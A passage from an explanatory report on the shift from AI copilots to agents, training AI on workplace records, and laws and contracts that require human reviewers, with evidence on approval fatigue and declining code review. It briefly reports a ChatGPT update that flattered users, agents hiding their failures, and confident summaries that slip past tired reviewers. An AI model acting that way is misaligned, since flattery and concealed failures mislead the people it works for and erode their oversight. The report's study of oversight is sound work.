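This is decent evidence that knowledgeable people delegate sensibly, but Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts. A user who writes precise instructions and confirms that the work is done may score higher on both. The evidence also concerns people who already have the knowledge. In the June survey of about 9,700 Claude users, 68% said they were learning more with AI, and heavy delegators were about as likely to say so as others. Anthropic acknowledges that this doesn't rule out a loss of skill, and people can misjudge how AI affects them. In a 2025 experiment by METR, an independent evaluator, sixteen experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it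 had made them 19% slower.

### From code completion to agents

The shift from copilots to agents has gone furthest in software. In 2021 GitHub released a preview of Copilot, which suggested the next few lines of code as a programmer typed. The programmer accepted or ignored them. By 2025 several companies were selling agents that could edit many files, run the program and fix what broke.

Cursor's figures give the clearest measure of the change. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote in *The third era of AI software development* (2026) that in March 2025 the company had two and a half times as many users of code completion as of its agent. Less than a year later, it had twice as many agent users as completion users. Cursor offers the copilot and the agent in the same product, and for many users the copilot stage lasted only a few years. That fits the view that copilots lead quickly to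 agents, though people would have moved towards agents anyway as AI models improved.

GitHub has since used agents to rebuild the software that runs its Copilot agent. Engineer's Codex describes the project in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026). The new version has more than 800,000 lines of code and took about three and a half months. One engineer, backed by a team, drove most of the work, and estimated that the rewrite would once have taken a whole team a year or two. The AI cost about $120,000.

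One person couldn't have closely read all the code at more than 7,000 lines a day. But a rewrite is unusually easy to check in other ways, because engineers can run the old and new programs on the same inputs and compare the results. A new product or a reply to an unusual complaint has no earlier version to compare against.

Across the industry, software output has grown less than coding activity. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. At the upper figure, each release involved about twice as much coding activity as before.

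One explanation is Trammell's model of linked tasks, in which output stays flat until machines can do nearly all of a workflow. Another is that code now waits for people to review it, test it or decide whether anyone wants it. Programmers may also be writing small tools for themselves that they never publish, in which case the number of releases understates the benefit. The weak rise in downloads suggests that customer demand is limited too, and fully automating coding would not change that.

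### AI companies as early adopters

Anthropic's staff may show what comes after the copilot stage. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, agents that employees ran interactively were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. A Korean summary of the study, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), puts the ratio at 19 to one in the research organisation.

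The agents spent about 80% of their session time waiting for a person, according to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). By Amdahl's law, even an infinitely fast agent would shorten such a session by only 20%, while eliminating the waiting would shorten it by 80%. A company whose agents wait this long would gain far more from removing human checks than from buying faster agents.

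Keeping agents busy may not matter to the business. Hochstein (2026) points out in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the study doesn't discuss whether it does. An idle agent costs little, and the employee may be spending the time on another agent or on a decision that deserves thought.

Employees already have too little time to read everything their agents produce. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that doing so would take even non-technical employees half the working week. Staff have responded with what the researchers call meta-work, such as building tools to monitor agents. Meta-work grew from 10% to 22% of their interactive sessions. This could lead to better supervision, because a good monitoring tool can direct a person to the file that matters. But such tools could also produce the refund clerk's one-line summaries on a larger scale.

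Juniors fell from 27% to 9% of Anthropic's new technical hires, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports, and hiring managers now put more weight on judgement and autonomy. Anthropic has so many applicants that it can hire people who learned their judgement elsewhere. If other employers also hire fewer juniors, fewer people will get the practice that Afrouzi and colleagues think future managers need.

Few other workplaces look like this yet. In Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude reported few layoffs but less hiring, and said the most valuable uses often came from reorganising roles around AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the wider evidence and found that the shift from doing work to checking it was clear in experiments but barely visible in labour-market data.

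AI research matters more than most work because it could speed up everything else. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) adds that the laboratory found no significant speed-up in its overall progress. AI capability had risen at a steady rate on the laboratory's internal measure, and it attributed one model's above-trend result to more computing power and investment in the organisation.

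Six weeks later, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. The News International reported the interview on 29 November in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

Both statements can be true. AI might be keeping progress steady as each further gain gets harder, or the speed-up might have begun after the period the October report covers. But the October report deserves more weight for now, because it relies on a measurement and the interview gives no comparable figure. The report suggests that a laboratory can hand most of its coding to AI and still be limited by people, computing power or the time experiments take.

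### Turning work into training data

Hybrid work could also speed up automation by training AI. Farboodi and colleagues assume that it does, and cite a report that OpenAI expects the whole economy to become a "Reinforcement Learning Machine", in which AI learns by practising on recordings of professionals' daily work. They also cite reports of companies building imitation offices, with an email inbox and a chat account, where AI can practise a whole job.

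Some employers have begun to record their employees' work. Katie Paul and Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported in 2026 that Meta was installing software on American employees' computers to capture mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes for training AI. AI companies also pay for work people have already done. Wired reported in January 2026 that OpenAI was asking contractors to upload real documents from past and current jobs, with confidential details removed. OpenAI wanted to use the documents to compare its agents with human professionals. Such comparisons can guide development without the documents becoming training data.

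These reports show what the companies intend, but no one has yet publicly proven that recordings of office work produce better office agents. A recording of mouse clicks may also leave out the reasons for them. For example, if a clerk calls the warehouse and then approves a refund, the log contains only the approval.

There is better evidence for narrower kinds of data. In September 2025 Cursor described training its code-completion model on records of which suggestions programmers accepted or rejected. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them 28% more often. GitHub said in 2026 that training on Microsoft employees' use of Copilot had raised acceptance of its suggestions in several programming languages. The call-centre assistant, which learned from the company's best workers, is another example.

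However, people can accept suggestions they should reject. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that was too flattering. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training, and later said this had probably weakened its safeguards against flattery. Like Tesla's inattentive customers, a refund clerk who approves summaries without reading the messages would teach the agent that it can leave out the smoke.

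Contracts keep AI companies from training on much of the most useful data. Anthropic and OpenAI don't train on business customers' data unless the customer agrees. In August 2025 Anthropic began asking consumers for permission to train on new chats and coding sessions, and in April 2026 GitHub began training on individual Copilot subscribers' use unless they opted out. Neither change applied to business customers. The companies can therefore train more freely on a freelancer's use than on a bank's, although an agent would probably learn more about how an office works from the bank's records. A bank can still use its own records to improve its own agent. Its hybrid stage then speeds up its own automation but not its competitors', so automation is slower than under the free sharing in Farboodi and colleagues' model.

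### After the user accepts

Anthropic can tell that a user let Claude finish a task, but usually not whether the result was good. It acknowledges that it can't observe whether people later use or discard the code from a session. It also can't see all the checking done elsewhere, so when work looks unsupervised on the API, Anthropic may not know whether anyone reviews it before it reaches a customer.

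An employer can follow the work for longer. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* found that Anthropic's engineers deleted or reversed agent-written code no more often than human-written code. This is reassuring about obvious mistakes, but engineers can only reverse a mistake that somebody notices, so the result could also mean that people examine agents' code less closely. The study's comparison of 192 engineers who adopted agents with 74 who hadn't is also limited because the study didn't randomly assign them.

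The shop could do better with records it already has by matching every refund its clerks approved with later complaints about the same product, then checking whether the first customer had mentioned smoke. The AI supplier couldn't do this from its own records, because a later complaint may reach the shop by telephone.

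## Rules that require a human reviewer, and evidence on whether review works

A shop could use records like these to work out when a human check is no longer worth its cost, but in some kinds of work a law or union contract requires a person to stay regardless. Such rules can keep people working alongside AI long after the technology has stopped needing them. They can also make the work safer, but only if the reviewer can do what the rule assumes. The evidence on that is discouraging for reviewers who approve a machine's output all day, and better for those who form their own view before seeing it.

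### What Article 14 asks of an overseer

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers. A shop's refund agent would probably fall outside it. Developers must build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them in use. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) summarises what overseers must be able to do: watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse it, and intervene. They must also stay alert to automation bias. Under another article, the organisation using the system must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

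Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. A trained manager with a monitoring screen and a stop button might be enough. The main exception is software that identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces, where two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The EU's data-protection law comes closer to making a human-AI hybrid permanent, because it restricts purely automated decisions with serious effects, such as refusing a loan. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can be such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily, so a bank can't comply just by having a clerk pass the score along.

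The Act is vague about how well overseers must understand the system, as Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) point out in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. It also sets no minimum time per case and no share of errors that an overseer must catch.

Nobody yet knows how these duties will work in practice. Most were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment in force since 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems such as hiring software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The National Law Review gives the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

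### The last six feet at the port

The contract for dockworkers on the American East and Gulf Coasts bars fully automated equipment, but it lets employers introduce semi-automated equipment once they and the union, the International Longshoremen's Association, agree on staffing. The previous contract defined fully automated equipment as machinery "devoid of human interaction". The union's members ratified the current contract in February 2025, after a three-day strike in October 2024, and it runs until 30 September 2030.

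At Norfolk, Virginia, cranes stack containers by themselves, and a person at a remote desk takes over to lower each one onto a truck. In December 2024 Dennis Daggett, one of the union's leaders, said that operators stepped in only for the last six feet, and asked how long it would be before employers automated those too. Keeping a person for that step is sensible because a truck driver may be close by, but the contract bars employers from automating it before late 2030, however safe the machine becomes.

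West Coast port employers have had the right to automate since 2008, under a contract with a different union. Only a few terminals there have become highly automated, so factors other than a ban can also keep people at the controls.

### Two people on a freight train

American freight trains had crews of about five in the 1960s and two by the 1990s. The engineer drives, and the conductor deals with dispatchers, the cars and anything unusual. In 2024 the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) made two people the legal minimum in most cases. Several railroads sued, and on 11 August 2026 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit ruled against them by two votes to one in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026).

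Railroads can still run trains with one person. Smaller lines need only notify the FRA and adopt certain safety rules if they either carry no hazardous materials or were already running one-person trains at least two years before the rule took effect. The largest railroads need approval, which they get if they show that one person would be "as safe or safer than" two. They must then send in safety data every year.

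The FRA had little direct evidence that a second person prevents accidents. It pointed out that some trains are now almost three miles long, that a lone driver may fall ill or tire, and that the rate of accidents caused by human error rose by more than 40% between 2013 and 2022. But most trains had two people throughout those years, so the rise is little evidence about the safety of one-person crews. Regulators first took up the question after a train with a one-person crew derailed at Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in 2013 and killed 47 people. Canadian investigators could not conclude that a second person would have prevented the accident. In 2019 the FRA dropped an earlier version of the rule because its accident data didn't show that one-person trains were less safe.

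Opponents still make that argument. In *Eleventh Circuit Upholds “Full Crew” Railroad Regulation, 2-1*, the National Taxpayers Union objects that there is "no substantial data" behind the rule. The court said that a regulator may act on reasonable grounds without such data, so it upheld the rule without determining how many accidents it prevents.

The rule probably slows the move to smaller crews. The railroads told the court they would have switched to one-person crews without the rule, according to Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law.

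| Rule | Position in December 2026 | How the requirement could end |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | Law, but the duties start in December 2027 and August 2028 | Only by a change in the law |
| East and Gulf Coast dock contract | In force | The contract expires in September 2030 |
| US train crew rule | In force | A railroad shows that one person is as safe as two |

### The case for keeping a person

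Supporters of these rules want someone to be able to stop the machine or limit the damage when it fails. The FRA cited a 2013 accident in Casselton, North Dakota, where an oil train hit a derailed grain train and the crew took what the court called "heroic actions" to contain the fire. A computer can apply the brakes but can't walk down the track to deal with a burning car. BLET, the engineers' union, called the August ruling "an important victory for railroad safety". The union also has jobs to protect, but that doesn't make the safety argument wrong.

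These rules also aim to make someone answerable for the result. A rejected applicant can ask a named manager for reasons, and a manager who expects to be asked has a motive to look at the file. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Kathleen Mosier and others in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked automated advice more carefully. A legal duty may or may not make reviewers feel accountable.

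Rules also give people time to adjust. AT&T's operators had no such protection, and many ended up in lower-paid work or without a job. Dockworkers know that part of their work is safe until 2030, which is long enough to retrain or retire. This benefit doesn't depend on workers catching mistakes, as the other two largely do.

### Whether the required person can do the job

The best-known criticism of these rules is Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), which examined 41 policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some stress that a person has the final say, and some require the person's involvement to be "meaningful". Green found that all three approaches rely on people to judge when an algorithm is wrong. In the studies he reviewed, people were poor at this and often overrode the algorithm in the wrong cases.

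Green concludes that such policies create a false sense of security. An agency that would hesitate to let a flawed algorithm decide alone may adopt it because an official will sign off on each result, so the policy may put more flawed algorithms into use. When something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame the official, who had little chance of catching the fault.

Experiments on people working with AI support part of this. A 2024 analysis by Michelle Vaccaro and others, discussed by Margondai and colleagues, pooled 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse on average than whichever was better alone. Working together tended to improve results when the person was better than the AI and worsen them when the AI was better. If that pattern holds, a required reviewer who improves decisions today could make them worse after the AI has been upgraded a few times.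 However, most of the experiments used simpler systems than today's, and their results varied enormously. They also measured average accuracy, but a reviewer may be worth having because they catch a rare, dangerous error.

Green's evidence also predates AI agents and comes largely from people looking at scores, such as a defendant's estimated risk of reoffending. A judge has much less to check a risk score against than a radiologist, who looks at the scan itself and can find a cancer that the software missed.

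### Approval fatigue

Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents make the reviewer's job harder. Their position paper draws on other people's research, and some parts of its argument have much more evidence than others.

Approval fatigue occurs when an agent keeps asking for permission and its user gradually stops reading the requests. Programmers have described this happening to them, and it fits decades of research on monitoring. But a high approval rate doesn't prove that a reviewer has stopped reading. Suppose a clerk reviews 200 refunds a day and one of them is wrong. A perfect reviewer would approve 199, or 99.5%, while a clerk who never looked would approve all 200.

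An agent also produces plans, actions and explanations faster than a person can follow them. If the clerk spent two minutes on each of her two hundred approvals, she would need six hours and forty minutes. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

Mitchell and colleagues then argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" by wearing away the skill needed to do it. This claim goes beyond the evidence. The experiments on skill found losses mostly among learners who let AI do the work, and hardly any tested whether people could still catch a machine's mistakes.

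The last step is a feedback loop. Tired reviewers approve smooth, confident summaries. If developers treat those approvals as a sign of success, training will produce more such summaries, which are even easier to approve. Researchers have measured some of the links. For example, users prefer models that flatter them, and agents sometimes hide their failures. Nobody has shown the whole loop operating in a workplace, and Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential". A company could look for it by checking whether its agent's summaries become shorter and more confident as reviewers tire.

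For *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026) used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to write 8,356 risk scenarios from descriptions of job tasks. They report that 21.3% of the scenarios involve people losing skill or judgement, and that 97% of those arise when AI assists a worker instead of replacing one. These percentages show what the model tends to write when asked for risks, and La Malfa and colleagues warn against reading them as estimates of how often the risks occur. The 97% is also close to true by definition, since a worker AI has replaced can't come to rely on it too much.

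Forty-five workers rated the plausibility of a sample of the scenarios from their own occupations at 4.03 out of 5 on average. The scenarios could therefore help an employer list things to check.

### Twice as many changes and no larger share reversed

The strongest evidence against the pessimists comes from a software company that set out to double its engineers' output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally review before accepting, rose from a monthly average of 21.2 per active developer in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The researchers can tie about a 1.5-fold rise to each developer's own use of AI. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at the same time and may or may not be due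 to AI.

Human review did not keep up.

| | Before or early in the period | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI system reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, which suggests that weaker review did not let through much more bad code. Reversals per developer rose by about 40%, but total pull requests rose faster. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Human review declined for months without any sudden drop in quality, although the company was a favourable case, with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects.

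The company's reviewers had not obviously become careless, either. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Because total pull requests more than tripled, the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

As at Anthropic, though, the share of changes reversed may hold steady only because people are noticing a smaller share of the faults. Suppose 2% of changes are harmful and developers find half of them, so they reverse 1% of all changes. If AI doubles the harmful share to 4% and thinner review means developers find only a quarter of them, they still reverse 1%, but the share of changes with undiscovered faults triples from 1% to 3%. He and colleagues add that their measures don't capture defects, incidents or code that is becoming harder to maintain. Review also teaches programmers how their colleagues'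 code works, and counting reversals would not show whether that learning was lost.

Bodkin and colleagues found a similar decline in human review in leading open-source AI projects, where output rose and human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line of code. The decline matters more there than in most software because mistakes in the code that trains a model can end up in the model.

### Remedies and the evidence for them

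Mitchell and colleagues list more than twenty ways to help reviewers. The evidence for the main ones comes mostly from other kinds of work.

Researchers have tested **deliberate pauses** in experiments with AI. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos asked 199 people to choose healthier ingredients for meals using an AI system that was sometimes wrong. Some had to decide before they saw its suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These participants followed wrong suggestions less often than people who saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away, though they still followed many. They also liked the arrangement less, which gives software companies a reason not to offer it. The safety net in German breast screening works on the same principle.

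**Planted errors** are routine in airport security. Software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags, then tells screeners whether they spotted them. This measures how well screeners do and gives them practice at spotting weapons, which they would otherwise almost never see. If an office planted one error a day and a clerk caught 16 of 20 in a month, her true catch rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. After a year, the office would know it to within about five percentage points. The office would also need a reliable way to remove the planted errors before any money went out.

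The research on attention that Bainbridge drew on supports **breaks and rotation**. European rules normally limit airport screeners to twenty minutes of continuous viewing. A break can restore a clerk's attention, but it can't give her information that the agent's summary left out. Moving her between assisted and unassisted work might also keep her in practice, though this is a reasonable inference from other jobs and has not yet been shown for people who supervise agents.

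**Practice without AI** has the most obvious rationale, but the evidence for it is only indirect. Pilots best retained the skills they still used, and the Norwegian colonoscopists did about as well after AI was removed as before it was introduced. Neither study tested whether regular unaided practice makes people better at catching a machine's mistakes.

Employers could also monitor the reviewers, for instance by measuring whether they take longer over harder cases. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and easy to game. A reviewer who knows she is being timed can leave each case open for a minute without reading it.

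Bodkin and colleagues propose a stricter test for AI laboratories, called a comprehension audit. Independent auditors would pick a piece of research, and the people responsible would have to explain it without help from AI, as a student defends a thesis. If they couldn't, work on it would stop until they could. This directly addresses the problem of people approving work they don't understand, but it is still a proposal, and laboratories racing each other have little reason to adopt a rule that could halt their own projects.

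The company that He and colleagues studied relied mainly on a different remedy, having AI review AI. This handles the volume, but people still have to judge whether the AI reviewer is any good. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

### Rules that test the review

Critics of human-review rules mostly want to change them, not abolish them. Green would require an agency to show, before adopting an algorithm, that the algorithm is appropriate and that evidence supports the agency's plan for human oversight. The public would then review the agency's case. *Humans in the Loop* (2023), a law review article, similarly argues that lawmakers should regulate the whole system of person and machine instead of "carelessly placing a human in the loop".

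Wu and colleagues suggest deciding where people are needed by asking how easily someone can check the result, whether a mistake can be reversed, and how much harm it could do. An agent could probably handle the shop's refunds alone, because they would be easy to check and a mistake would be reversible and do little harm. A report of smoke would need a person, because it is hard to judge from a message whether a kettle is dangerous, and a fire can't be undone. Under a rule like this, the clerk would no longer make two hundred approvals a day. She would review the five complaints that mention smoke, injury or electric shock, with the original messages and enough time to read them. Someone would still have to check a sample of the rest, in case the agent had sorted them badly.

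A regulator could then require the shop to report how many planted hazards its clerks and its agent caught, and to add staff or withdraw the agent if the figure fell too low. The crew-size rule already has a similar requirement. A large railroad that wants to run a train with one person must first show that this will be as safe, and then report what happens. Article 14 sets no comparable test, so an employer could appoint a trained overseer and provide a stop button without knowing whether that person would notice when to press it.
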